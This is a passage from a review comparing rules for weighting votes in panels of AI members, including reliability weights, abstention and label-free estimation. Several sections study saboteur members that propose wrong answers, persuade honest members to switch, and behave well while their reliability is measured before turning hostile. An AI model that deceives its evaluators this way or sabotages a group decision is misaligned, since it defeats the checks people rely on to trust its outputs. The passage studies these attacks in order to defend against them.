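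The gains with saboteurs are far too large to be noise, but they depend on an unusual attacker. The saboteurs knew the correct answer, and when there were two of them, they proposed the wrong one in 87% of their first moves. Reversing their votes on a true-or-false claim therefore gave the right answer 87% of the time, which is how a panel with two saboteurs could be more accurate than one with none. A saboteur that answered wrongly only on a few chosen questions would give the voting rule much less of a pattern to use.

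The last row of the table shows why some known right answers are necessary. When two saboteurs consistently agreed with each other, the estimates rated them as more reliable than the honest member, because agreement alone can't show which side is right. Ai and colleagues' method avoids this problem by assuming that every member is better than chance. Even without saboteurs, the label-free rule in this test was 7.5 points less accurate than an equal vote, which suggests that the gains from their method may not carry over to every panel.

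With two saboteurs in the group, the method was right 93.3% of the time when it based its weights only on first answers, but 73.6% of the time when it also used the later rounds of discussion. The saboteurs' challenges had persuaded the honest member to change its answer.

Weighting by measured reliability also made the panel's reported confidence more accurate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16 for the equal vote, whose confidence is the share of members who agree. But using the same labelled questions to correct the equal vote's confidence reduced its gap to 0.6 points.

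Using a stronger model as the judge improved accuracy more than improving the weights did. In this separate method, which did not consult the panel, the model assessed arguments for and against each claim. It judged 78.8% of claims correctly, at a cost of about 0.15 cents per claim.

### Members that learn to abstain

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) describes a simpler rule that lets weak members abstain. Each member answers a series of practice questions and learns whether each answer was right. It then calculates the probability that its own reliability is above one half, and votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. A member that started with no information about its reliability and got three of five questions right would calculate a probability of about 65%, so it would vote at a threshold of 50% but abstain at 75%.

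Karge proves that the group's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, under conditions that extend the jury theorem. The proof assumes that each member's reliability is fixed, that practice and final questions are of the same kind, and that members err independently. Karge tested the rule in computer simulations and presents language models only as a possible application.

Abstention helps most when some members are worse than chance. If three members are each right 70% of the time and two are each right 40% of the time, an equal vote of all five is right 65.5% of the time. If the two weak members abstain, accuracy rises to 78.4%, the same as with log-odds weights.

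The panel of five used earlier has two members at 90% accuracy and three at 60%, so everyone is better than chance. With enough practice, all five would vote, and the group would be no more accurate than with an equal vote. Short practice also causes errors, because after nine questions, with a threshold of 50%, a member at 60% has a 27% chance of abstaining and a member at 40% has the same chance of voting.

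### A good record earned on easier questions

All rules that rely on past results assume that the next questions will resemble the earlier ones. The table shows what different rules would do when three independent members answer a yes-or-no question and this assumption fails for one of them. A and B have been right 75% of the time and still are. C was right 95% of the time on easier questions but is right only 60% of the time on the current ones. The results for Armstrong's rule assume that each member's confidence matches its record. Those for Stan and Napoletano's rule assume that b is 0.58, κ is 2 and each member makes one move.

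| Rule | Weights of A, B and C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 1, 1, 1 | 78.8% |
| Log-odds weights from the record | 1.10, 1.10, 2.94 | 60% |
| Stan and Napoletano | −0.21, −0.21, 1.71 | 60% |
| Armstrong | 0.75, 0.75, 0.95 | 78.8% |
| Karge | 1, 1, 1 | 78.8% |
| Ai and colleagues, estimated from current questions | 1.10, 1.10, 0.41 | 78.8% |

With log-odds weights, C alone decides the outcome. The same happens under Stan and Napoletano's rule, which gives A and B negative weights because they are below the panel's average. The rules of Armstrong and Karge avoid the loss because no member's weight can exceed 1, so C can't outweigh A and B together.

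Armstrong's rule loses this protection when every member gives a different answer, as often happens when the answers are programs. It then selects C until C's corrected confidence falls below 75%, which takes about 21 results on the new questions at the expected error rate. The method of Ai and colleagues can adapt before the right answers are known, but it needs many answers to the new questions, and the members' errors must be independent. MiniRep would also reduce C's weight if C's answers conflicted with those of A and B, by an amount that depends on the other checks.

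A saboteur can create this situation deliberately by behaving well while the panel measures its reliability. Stan and Napoletano tested this with two saboteurs. Voting weighted by measured reliability gave the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 37% for an equal vote. When the saboteurs had already turned hostile on 20% of the labelled questions, the weighted vote's accuracy rose to 45%. Remeasuring reliability regularly therefore limits how long such an attack can work, as long as the new measurements include questions on which the saboteurs misbehave.

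They also tested the weights on new questions, by measuring reliability on two sets of claims and applying the resulting weights to a third. The weighted panel was more accurate than an equal vote on two of the three sets, scoring 79.1% against 77.9% on one of them. When they applied the weights to a set of medical research questions, the advantage in accuracy disappeared.
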